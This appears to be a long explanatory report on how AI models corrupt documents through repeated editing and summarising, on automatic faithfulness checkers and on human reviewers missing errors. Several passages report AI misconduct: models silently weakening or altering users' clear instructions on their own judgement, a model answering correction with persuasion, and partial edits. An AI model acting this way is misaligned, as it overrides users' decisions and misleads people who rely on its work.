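Short trials are also a poor way to choose between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits, but Kimi's was 16 points higher after 20.

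### Whether better tools would help

Laban and colleagues repeated the test with four GPT models in a simple harness, software that let the models read, write and delete files and run Python programs. All four did worse than they had without tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. GPT 5.4 scored highest of the four, at 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without.

Willison objected to this part of the study in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a discussion of the paper on the technology forum Hacker News. Willison argued that reading a whole file and then writing it all out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Harnesses for programmers usually let a model replace one passage without rewriting the rest of the file. The models in the study could have written Python programs to do this. GPT 5.4 used code for 45 per cent of its edits, but it wrote out the new files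 itself for about half of its edits.

Another Hacker News user, a developer of coding tools, doubted that replacing passages is more accurate than rewriting the file, and a different user suspected that harnesses replace passages mainly to save time and money. Several pointed out that most office workers have never heard of a harness and give their documents to a chatbot.

A targeted edit cannot change text outside the passage it replaces, but it can replace the wrong passage. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested several ways of specifying where an edit should go, using 640 edits to program files. If the edit quotes the text to be replaced and the quotation is wrong, the software finds no match and the edit visibly fails. If the edit gives a line number and somebody has since added a line above it, the software overwrites the wrong line. In the test, a shift of one line silently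 corrupted 99.1 per cent of files.

Targeted edits also don't suit every task. Splitting a ledger by category, for example, moves every entry. A harness could still protect the figures by having the model only assign each entry a category and using an ordinary program to move the entries unchanged.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. To pass, a model had to make the requested change and preserve certain parts of the file that it had no reason to touch. GPT-5.5 passed 67 per cent of the tasks in Codex, a harness that let it write and run its own programs, but only 14 per cent with a fixed set of document tools. This supports Willison's point that such results depend heavily on the harness.

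Even in the better harness, GPT-5.5 failed a third of the tasks, and it did much worse on those with many connected steps. This is not a rate of corruption, because a failure could mean only that an edit was unfinished. But Jiang and colleagues identify destructive editing as one of three common types of failure. For example, models turned structured objects into plain text or broke spreadsheet formulas.

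Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, written by the DELEGATE-52 researchers, later accepted much of this criticism. It called the benchmark a stress test and said that its harness does not represent commercial systems, which can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. It gave no figures for how much these measures help.

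### Limits of a simulated workflow

DELEGATE-52 repeats edits in a way that people don't at work, such as splitting a ledger and merging it again ten times in a row. Users also check some of the results and ask for corrections, whereas the test passes every error on to the next edit. If a model deletes some entries, a later instruction may even be impossible to carry out. The scores therefore apply best to work that nobody checks between steps.

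The round-trip method can also make a model look better than it is, because it measures whether the content survives, not whether the model did the edit well, and a half-finished edit is easier to undo. In a review by GPT 5.4 of about 12,400 individual edits from the study, the models had at least attempted the task in 94 per cent, but in 17 per cent they had carried out only part of the instruction.

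The study has no human baseline, as one commenter on Hacker News pointed out. A person retyping a ledger 20 times would also make mistakes. A fairer comparison would be a person using cut and paste, which does not change the figures, though the person could still lose an entry or put it in the wrong file.

The method works less well for pictures. Laban and colleagues also had nine image models edit six photographs, with instructions such as giving the trees autumn colours and then making them green again. After 20 edits, the highest score was 30. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because an autumn picture does not record which shade of green each leaf had. The score also compared colours and pixels, not meaning, so harmless changes of texture would also have lowered it.

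### Newer models

All 19 models are now behind the best available. OpenAI's scores on this test rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Today's models would very probably score higher, but nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 results for them. The 2026 figures are therefore better evidence of how the damage builds up than of how much a current model would cause.

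*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured another kind of silent change in current models. The test used 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that had already been negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the user's instructions without mentioning it in 43 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the other 13 models combined.

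These changes do not look like copying errors, so more accurate copying would do little to prevent them. AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude drafts, and in about three quarters of cases the model's reply was that it had substituted its own judgement. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the gap between the Claude models and the rest suggests that training has a large influence. AlShikh tested only single requests, so the study does not show whether the changes build up over repeated edits.

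### Copies of copies

One Hacker News user compared repeated AI editing to making "a Xerox copy of your latest Xerox copy". In both cases, each version is made from the one before, so it keeps the old errors and adds new ones. But repeated photocopying makes a page visibly worse, while a wrong figure in an AI-edited ledger looks as clear as the correct one it replaced.

When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7. The losses slowed but did not stop. Most of the loss came from varying the edits. In a smaller test, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after ten repeats of the same round trip, but 66.9 when the round trips varied.

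Losses from repeated summarising can level off. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash pass on a short news article about library renovations 100 times, instructing it to share the important parts. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, and the text changed little after that. Names and places tended to survive, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared early.

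Most of these losses were omissions, which the instruction encouraged, so they are not errors in DELEGATE-52's sense. But they removed details that a reader would need to judge the story. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran five such experiments with different kinds of text, and readers rated the final versions more credible and polished than the originals.

When Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly rewrite the same scientific claims, the share of claims made less certain stayed almost flat, so the accumulated change was mostly towards greater certainty. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that when text was repeatedly translated out of English and back, the amount of distortion depended on the languages in between, including how similar they were to English and how common they were in the training data.

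When AI edits do not depend on one another, such as converting a ledger to euros and sorting it by recipient, a user can make each version separately from the original so that errors do not accumulate. When each edit builds on the last, the user has to keep the earlier versions for comparison. Giving the model only the passage that needs changing and pasting the result back is safer still, because the model then cannot alter the rest of the document.

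## Automatic checks of a summary against its source

In the round-trip test of AI editing, a program could compare the final document directly with the original, because both should have had the same content. A summary ought to differ from its source, so a checking program has to work out which differences are errors. Here is a short invented source:

> The clinic treated 412 patients in 2025, up from 360 in 2024. The average wait fell from 31 days to 26. These waits do not include patients who needed surgery.

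And here is a summary of it:

> The clinic treated 421 patients in 2025. The average wait fell from 31 days to 26 because the clinic hired more nurses.

The summary changes 412 to 421, drops the note about surgery and adds a cause.

### Matching numbers, names and quotations

The simplest check extracts every number, name, date and quotation from the summary and looks for each one in the source. In the example, it extracts 421, 2025, 31 and 26, finds the last three and flags 421. It misses the other two errors because the dropped note left nothing in the summary to look up, and the added cause contains no number or name.

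This method suits quotations well, because every word inside quotation marks should be in the source. In the broadcasters' study, it would have flagged the union leader's words that Perplexity altered. Numbers are harder to check. If the summary had given the 2025 total as 360, which is the 2024 total, every number in it would still have matched. A correct summary can also contain numbers that are not in the source. "About 14 per cent more patients" is right, but a program would raise a false alarm because 14 does not appear in the source.

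Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, designed a more tolerant test for numbers, as part of a score that also covers names and relations. It accepts a number that is the same after reformatting (such as "2.5K" for "2,500"), refers to the same date, follows from the source by arithmetic (such as the sum of two quarters' sales), or lies within 5 per cent of a number in the source. A 5 per cent tolerance is reasonable for a city's population but not for an invoice. The test would accept the changed figure in the example, because 421 is only 2.2 per cent more than 412.

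The evidence for CHI is weak. Its best-known result is a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, but this compares the average scores of 16 summarising systems with ratings that cover fluency, coherence and relevance as well as consistency. The correlation with consistency, the rating closest to faithfulness, was 0.25. For individual summaries, the number score correlated at only 0.08 with human ratings. The paper also seems to contain a mistake, because its formula for the number score cannot give more than about 0.64 (2e divided by 2e + 3), yet one worked example gives 0.95.

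*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives a rare count of the false alarms from a rule that checks numbers. GauntletScore is a commercial checker that combines several models with a few fixed rules, one of which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In a test on 29,320 claims, this rule decided the verdict on 136. It rejected 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones.

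### Testing each claim

A source entails a claim if anyone who accepts the source also has to accept the claim. To test a summary for entailment, a program first splits it into single claims:

1. The clinic treated 421 patients in 2025.
2. The average wait fell from 31 days to 26.
3. The wait fell because the clinic hired more nurses.

A model then estimates the probability that the source supports each claim. The program flags the first claim because it conflicts with the source, and the third because nothing in the source supports it.

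Splitting the summary's second sentence into parts helps because the sentence is mostly right, and a model that checks it all at once may miss the added cause.

Entailment checks usually miss the dropped note. *QAFactEval* (2021) explains that some of them compare a claim with each sentence of the source and keep the highest score. The source's sentence about waits gives the second claim the highest possible score, so the next sentence, which limits the finding, doesn't affect the result. A model that processes the whole source at once could reject the claim as too broad, but only if it connects the two sentences.

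Katwe and colleagues describe a summary of a bank's results that included the revenue and interest income but left out 1.5 billion dollars set aside for bad loans. MiniCheck, a widely used entailment checker, gave it a perfect score because the source supported every sentence in the summary.

### Asking both texts the same questions

Question-based checks work in four steps, described in *QAFactEval*. The program picks a phrase from the summary, such as "421 patients", and writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "How many patients did the clinic treat in 2025?" It then answers the question from the source and compares the two answers. The source gives 412, so the program flags the figure. For the added cause, the program writes a question about why the wait fell and finds no answer in the source.

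*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes a check that uses yes-or-no questions. If a question can be answered from the summary but not from the source, the program counts an unsupported addition. Such questions can miss a changed number. For example, the answer to "Did the clinic treat more than 400 patients?" is yes for both texts even if they give different numbers above 400.

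*LongSumEval* (2026) describes a system that also works in the other direction, writing questions about the source and trying to answer them from the summary. The question "Which patients do the waits leave out?" has an answer in the source but none in the summary, which shows that the summary dropped the note.

### Using a language model as judge

A language model can also compare the two texts in one step. It is given both texts and an instruction that defines what counts as an error, and it returns a verdict. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instructed its judges to flag a text if any substantive claim contradicted the source or lacked support in it, and to pass one that merely left out details. With that instruction, a judge should flag the patient total and the nurses but not the missing note. In one of the paper's examples, which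 resembles the changed figure, a news report gave the number of attackers killed as three, and the summary gave it as four.

A different instruction could have the judge look for omissions, but the judge would then have to decide which ones matter. A judge's own knowledge can also affect its verdicts. For example, DeepSeek apparently marked down faithful texts because their facts were odd.

If each method works as intended, it catches these errors:

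| Check | Changed figure | Dropped note | Added cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | yes | no | no |
| Entailment of each claim | yes | usually not | yes |
| Questions from the summary | yes | no | yes |
| Questions from the source | yes | yes | no |
| Language model as judge | yes | only if told to look | yes |

### Finding what a summary leaves out

Checks that start from the summary can favor summaries that leave things out. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) defines a score that is highest when the summary contains a correct subset of the source's information. "The average wait fell from 31 days to 26" would therefore get the highest score as a summary of the clinic's report.

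To find omissions, a program has to list the facts in the source and look for each one in the summary. The example summary omits two, the note about surgery and the 2024 total. Only the note changes what the rest of the summary means, so the program also needs some way to judge importance.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses doctors' past decisions to find omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays. It cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 most important sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. The program flags any that are missing.

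Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a system that had a language model judge importance. The check took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary. Counting flags that only one doctor accepted is generous. The doctors also reviewed only flagged sentences, so the study does not show how many omissions the program missed.

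*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses a less direct method. It changes one fact in the source, for example from "surgery" to "physiotherapy", and uses a language model to measure how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes. The probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions surgery and hardly change if it doesn't.

A test of the new method used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a particular fact and the other omitted it; in 24 pairs, that fact was a qualification. The score is the chance that a method rates a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Exact matching scored 0.51, an entailment model 0.64 and the new method between 0.76 and 0.83. But the new method reacts to wording as well as meaning, and after a correction for this, a simpler version scored only 0.59 to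 0.62. To use the method, someone also has to choose which fact to test.

### How accurate current checkers are

The usual test for checkers is a benchmark described in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. A checker receives a document and a statement, and has to decide whether the document supports the statement. The test set has 29,320 claims from 11 collections, with labels from people. About 78 per cent of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would be right 78 per cent of the time. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, which gives such a checker only 50 per cent:

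```
balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted
                         + share of unsupported claims flagged)
```

In October 2025, *HalluGuard* reported a score of 77.6 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model. In November 2026, GauntletScore reached 79.5 per cent, about the same as the best published single model. By this measure, checkers have improved little in a year.

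GauntletScore asks models from three companies about each claim, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On average across the collections, it accepted 82 per cent of supported claims and caught 77 per cent of unsupported ones. Its two cheaper models both confidently accepted about one claim in five, and 98.7 per cent of those claims were supported. Confident agreement between these models is therefore a good sign that a claim is supported, but it covers only a minority of claims. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and published its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score.

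Results vary a lot with the material. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 91 per cent on one collection and 60 per cent on another. The other leading checkers did no better on the second collection. On full news articles with summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, although its balanced accuracy there was the highest published.

Liu and colleagues found that models with similar scores can make opposite kinds of error. They tested six models on 2,675 AI-written texts, including summaries, of which 943 contradicted the source or went beyond it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and a small, cheap model from Perplexity both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7 per cent. Perplexity's model missed 31.5 per cent of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 28.8 per cent.

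Perplexity's model caught 96 per cent of texts with three or more marked errors but only 57 per cent of those with one, where a reader would most need help. GPT-6 Sol caught 91 per cent of the single-error texts. A judge's stated confidence does little to reveal its wrong verdicts. Across several kinds of error, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90 per cent confident in 69 per cent of the verdicts it got wrong.

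### Errors in the human labels

All these scores treat the human labels as correct, but some labels are wrong or ambiguous. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 collections in LLM-AggreFact. They used language models to pick out 344 examples whose labels looked doubtful, then judged those themselves. They found that 117 of the 1,749 (6.7 per cent) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1 per cent) were ambiguous. One ambiguous claim, about the "Red Devils", was correct only for someone who knew that this is a nickname for Manchester United.

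MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models after Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases. The other models' scores rose by more, but part of that rise was inevitable because the researchers re-examined only labels that models had disputed. The set of news summaries changed most, with claims labelled unsupported falling from 47 to 21. GauntletScore has its largest lead on the same set, so that lead may partly reflect faulty labels.

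People also tend to overlook a single error in an otherwise good summary. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human labels follow that rule. It had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the human labels with the lowest and the average sentence score in each summary. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels matched the average more closely for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

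They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. Mistaken labels like these lower a careful checker's score, because a program that finds one wrong figure in a long summary loses points if a person has passed the summary.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), which covers a related task, concludes that score differences of less than 5 points may reflect faulty labels more than ability. The five best published systems on LLM-AggreFact are within about one point of each other, so their ranking is very little evidence of which is better.

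### Why most warnings can be false

The usefulness of a checker also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 40 of 1,000 claims are wrong, which is close to the share of AI Overview claims that conflicted with a cited page. A checker catches 80 per cent of wrong claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

```
wrong claims flagged:     80% of 40  = 32   (8 missed)
correct claims flagged:    5% of 960 = 48
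warnings that are right:  32 of 80   = 40%
```

Sixty per cent of this checker's warnings are false, even though its balanced accuracy of 87.5 per cent is higher than that of any system on the benchmark. The next table repeats the calculation with measured rates for texts from RAGTruth, which is part of the benchmark and is also the collection Liu and colleagues used. The comparison is only rough because GauntletScore judged single claims and the other two judged whole texts.

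| Checker | Wrong claims found, of 40 | False alarms, of 960 | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| Perplexity's model | 27 | 31 | 47% |
| GauntletScore | 36 | 145 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38 | 276 | 12% |

GPT-6 Sol may be the best choice for someone who would otherwise check every claim by hand, even though it looks worst in the last column. They would read 314 claims instead of 1,000 and miss only two errors. Someone who would otherwise check nothing has good reason to switch it off, because it raises 276 false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson warn that people learn to ignore a checker that gives false alarms.

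The problem grows as summaries improve. If only 4 claims in 1,000 were wrong, the checker in the invented example would find about 3 of them and still raise 50 false alarms.

False alarms can also distort published error rates. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, which put the hallucination rates of four leading developers' latest models between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent. Vectara measures these rates with an automatic checker. If a checker wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct summaries, a model that makes no errors will appear to have an error rate of 5 per cent.

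### Favouring words from the source

Some measures work while the model is writing the summary, and others make the summary easier to check later. Before the model picks each word, *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises the score of every word that occurs in the source. Suppose the source contains "412" but not "421", and the model gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. Adding 2 to the score of "412" multiplies its odds by about 7.4 and raises its probability to 92 per cent.

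With Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, this method raised an automatic measure of factual consistency on short news summaries to 67, compared with 52 for the best rival method. But when the supplied passage contradicted what the model had learned, Llama 2 13B gave the passage's answer at most 26 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 74 per cent with a rival method. Boosting also can't prevent a summary from using the wrong number from the source, because it boosts 360 and 412 equally.

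### Links to the source and stored copies

A summariser can link each claim to the passage behind it, so that a reader can check the claim without searching the whole source. But the linked passage may not support the claim. Of the two audits of Google's AI Overviews, one found that 11 per cent of claims lacked support on the cited pages, and the other estimated that 43 per cent of cited statements did.

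A safer method would be to have the model quote the passage that supports each claim, and have an ordinary program search for the quotation in the source. If the model has invented or altered the words, the program finds no match and can reject the claim. A match proves that the passage exists, but not that it supports the claim. For example, the model could cite a sentence about waiting times for a claim about hiring nurses, and the quotation would still match.

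Links help less with omissions, since a missing fact has no link. But a reader who followed the link to the sentence about waits would probably see the note about surgery just after it. GauntletScore can produce reports that list the passages behind each verdict. Hobbs and Hinson did not use these reports in their test, so their results do not show whether the lists help people find errors.

Nobody can run the checks in this section without the source, just as nobody could restore the original digits in the Xerox scans from the files alone. It is better to save the text exactly as the model received it than to keep only the web address, because the page may change, as the weather pages cited in AI Overviews did. For a scanned document, it is better to keep the image of the page too, in case the software misread it.

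### Planted test documents

Kriesel printed a page of known numbers so that anyone could test a scanner. An organisation can test AI summaries in a similar way by inventing documents whose important figures, qualifications and gaps are known in advance. It can then process them with the same software and instructions as its real documents and count the details that are changed, missing or added in the summaries.

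A test with planted facts needs many more facts than Kriesel's did, because he could find a wrong digit on any page within seconds. If a summariser gets 100 planted facts right, its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, since a system with that rate would get all 100 right about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 facts without an error. The documents should also resemble the real ones in length and subject, because error rates vary widely with the material.

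Researchers already test models with documents whose contents they know. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, for example, planted facts in long texts based on Balzac's novels. Google DeepMind (2024) published 860 of the examples in FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers keep to a supplied document, and held back 859 so that developers could not tune their models to them. An organisation should keep its test documents private for the same reason. Both tests measured models, so they do not show how many errors planted documents would prevent in an office.

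Planted documents can also test the checker. The summaries that Katwe and colleagues scored included some with deliberately swapped numbers and reversed relations. An organisation could do the same, mixing in some correct summaries, to measure the checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate on its own kind of document. The calculation per 1,000 claims requires both rates.

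## Whether human readers catch the errors

Many products that write summaries or drafts leave the last check to a person. Apple tells iPhone users to verify summarised headlines, and hospitals rely on doctors to correct AI-drafted notes. Which errors people can catch depends partly on what they can compare the text with. A doctor can open the patient's records, and a police officer may remember the incident in a draft report, but someone reading a news alert often has only general knowledge to check it against.

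### A crash that the summaries left out

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied people who saw an event and later read an account of it. They first tested how well AI systems summarise a video, using two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and meets the driver. The clips differ only in the sign at the junction, which is either a stop sign or a yield sign (the American "give way").

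ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt asked for at least 300 factual, neutral words with nothing invented. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Every summary contained between 7 and 21 errors, and on average they omitted 51.6 per cent of the details the researchers considered central. Twelve also added details, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles.

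Two clips and one prompt are too few to estimate a general error rate, and Flash-Lite is a small model from an older generation. But a long, fluent description of a crash video can evidently omit the crash, and a reader who has not seen the video cannot tell that it is missing.

### What people remembered afterwards

In the second part, 328 American adults watched one of the clips online. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video, including one about which sign the car had approached. The researchers had edited a ChatGPT summary so that some people read about the right sign and others about the wrong one.

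Among participants who read about the right sign, 83.6 per cent answered correctly. The figure fell to 44.8 per cent, no better than guessing, among those who read about the wrong one. Хусаинов (2026), in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a detailed Russian account of the experiment, reports that participants still remembered the video in general, averaging 91.4 per cent on the other 11 questions.

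The accurate summary reminded people of the right answer, so the gap between the groups combines the help from one text with the harm from the other. A simple model gives an idea of how many people relied on the summary. Suppose a fraction f took the sign from the summary whatever they had seen, and everyone else ignored the summary and answered from memory with accuracy q:

```
right sign in the summary:    f + (1 − f) · q = 0.836
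wrong sign in the summary:        (1 − f) · q = 0.448
followed the summary:         f = 0.836 − 0.448 ≈ 0.39
accuracy of everyone else:    q = 0.448 / 0.612 ≈ 0.73
```

On these assumptions, about four people in ten followed the summary. Some of them may never have noticed the sign, in which case the summary added a detail they lacked instead of replacing one they remembered. The test can't distinguish these cases, but in both a reviewer would miss the error.

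The psychologists Loftus, Miller and Burns had used the same swap of signs in the 1970s, with slides of an accident. According to SmarterArticles, misleading information did more harm when people received it just before the memory test than straight after the event, presumably because their memory had faded by then. This suggests that writing down the important facts before opening the AI's draft would be a useful precaution for police officers and people checking meeting minutes.

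The experiment covers only part of a reviewer's job. Participants had to answer questions about the video, not correct the summary, and people looking for mistakes might do better. The planted error was also small. Anyone who had watched the clip would probably have noticed that the collision was missing.

The experiment also doesn't test reviewers who can check the source, such as an officer with body-camera footage. Replaying the clip would show which sign it was. But people usually reopen a source because something seems wrong, and someone who now remembers a yield sign will see nothing wrong with a summary that mentions one.

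### Whether a label helps

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read about the wrong sign, 46.3 per cent of the AI group and 43.4 per cent of the transcriber group answered correctly. Each group had only about 80 people, so the study could have missed a real benefit of ten percentage points, but labelling a summary as AI-written clearly does not solve the problem. Participants' trust in AI made no significant difference either.

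*First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, may help to explain why. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but the AI summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants said they were. Participants were already sceptical, and the study concludes that making them more sceptical may not help if they don't realise that the summary has affected their judgement.

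A misleading text can also weaken people's memory of correct details. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an earlier experiment in which people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots mixed false points with true ones. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it* reports that people given these versions remembered less of the article's real content and were less confident about what they did remember.

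### Doctors who review AI drafts

Doctors are better placed to catch errors than the participants in these experiments, because they know the subject and can check the records. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior doctors assessed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a language model had written them. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that the AI summaries contained more omissions and inaccuracies, while invented details were about equally common in both. Yet the reviewers rated the two kinds the same for overall quality and preferred neither, which suggests that such ratings are a poor test of whether the details are right.

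NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, tried AI-drafted summaries on 100 admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of those written by doctors. But senior doctors reviewing the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the ones that began as AI drafts. This tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes is called automation bias. A hospital that took light editing as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong here. The senior doctors did find errors, though, so a second reader can be useful.

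A pilot at Stanford had a more favourable result. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that doctors used AI-written text in their final notes for 57 per cent of 384 discharges, and that missing details were the main concern. Stanford (2026) describes the summaries as safe and reports lower burnout scores among those who used the tool. Part of the safety evidence is detailed feedback on 100 summaries, which can reveal the errors doctors noticed but not how many they missed.

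Reviewers can at least learn where errors are most likely. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and found inaccuracies in 10 per cent, invented information in 42 per cent and important omissions in 47 per cent. Inaccuracies and inventions were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may make errors at different rates and in different places, but a hospital could use the same method to find where its current system makes errors.

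AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note, leave the doctor to check the text partly from memory. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026), a company paper on testing medical AI, cites a May 2026 audit by Ontario's Auditor General in which 12 of 20 such products recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. That figure counts products, so it doesn't show how often notes contain errors. A wrong but real drug name is as easy to overlook as a wrong digit in a scan, and the crash experiment gives reason to doubt that being at the consultation is enough for the doctor to catch it.

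### A records assistant that was easy to use

In August 2026 Bodanki, Capone and colleagues published a seven-hospital study of Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises inpatients' records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that 97.8 per cent of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use. An automatic checker divided 671 of the tool's summaries into 40,452 single claims and flagged 11.79 per cent of them as invented, or about 7 of the 60 claims in an average summary.

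The checker had agreed with doctors on 286 of 295 claims (96.95 per cent). Even if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and false alarms made up the same share of its later flags, about five invented claims per summary would remain. But the 295 claims came from only five summaries, so the checker's accuracy is uncertain.

Although the tool was convenient, only 45.9 per cent of the clinicians were comfortable relying on it with little checking. The survey measured attitudes but did not record how often people checked a claim or found an invented one.

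If a doctor needed 20 seconds to find each of 60 claims in the records, checking one summary would take 20 minutes. Stanford estimates that writing a discharge summary, which is a different kind of document, takes 15 to 30 minutes. A thorough check could therefore use up most of the time saved, so busy people have a strong reason to check only a few claims.

A few checks are less likely to find an error when errors are rarer. If errors were spread evenly, a doctor who checked five random claims would find at least one invented claim 47 per cent of the time at an error rate of 11.79 per cent (1 − 0.8821^5), but only 5 per cent of the time at a rate of 1 per cent. Most users of a better tool would thus find no errors in their first few checks, and they might reasonably stop checking while errors continued to reach patients' records.

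On average, the summaries drew on only 5.8 per cent of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, since medical notes often repeat one another. But a doctor who checks every claim in the summary still won't learn what was in the notes the tool left out.

Because the tool is inconsistent, readers can find some doubtful claims by generating a summary twice and comparing the versions. When users regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9 per cent of 385 pairs. Scanning a page twice could similarly help on the Xerox machine that made different errors each time. However, many of the differences between summaries may only be in which points they include, and the comparison will not reveal an error that appears in both.

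### Invented quotations in print

Journalists and authors also review what they publish and have a strong interest in getting quotations right. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes two cases from 2026 in which false quotations still reached readers. The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier that year, Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, lost his job for publishing AI-invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent.

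Both writers wrote about AI, so they probably knew the risk. Two cases can't show how common such errors are, and newsrooms published false quotations long before AI. But these two do show that ordinary editing gives little protection against this kind of error. An editor reading for sense will query a quotation that is out of character or badly phrased, but an invented quotation may be neither. The person quoted may recognise the mistake at once, but usually sees the text only after publication. Searching the interview notes for the exact words would expose the error earlier.

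Asking the chatbot to confirm a quotation is no substitute for checking the source. Axios reports a Harvard study in which consultants challenged an AI model about answers they believed were wrong. The model responded with persuasion instead of corrections, and the persuasion increased as they pushed back.

### What makes an error noticeable

Readers without the source can notice an error only if it conflicts with something else they know or can see, such as the relative sizes of the rooms on the Xerox floor plan or the ascending order of the figures in the table of costs. Such clues are unreliable. If 65 becomes 85 in a column that reads 58, 60, 65, 90, the figures are still in ascending order. A printed total is a stronger safeguard because changing any single figure makes the sum wrong, but readers will notice only if they add up the column.

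Language models can remove the clues to an error as they make it, as when Llama 4 Scout replaced a battle's implausible date with a plausible one. Readers who look for oddities will miss errors that a model has made look normal.

Omissions are even harder to notice, but readers can check a document against their own list of what that kind of document should contain. A crash report should state who hit whom, and a summary of a drug trial should give the dose, the comparison and the duration. A reader with such a list can notice that something is missing without knowing the missing information, and then look it up.

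Consulting the original helps most when people do it even if nothing looks wrong. When there isn't time to check everything, it makes sense to start with the details that would do the most harm if lost or changed, such as doses, sums of money, names, quotations and the word "not".

An organisation can also measure how well its reviewers do by giving them practice drafts with known errors, along with the time and access to sources they normally have. Sim and colleagues used just one wrong road sign to find out how many people would accept it.
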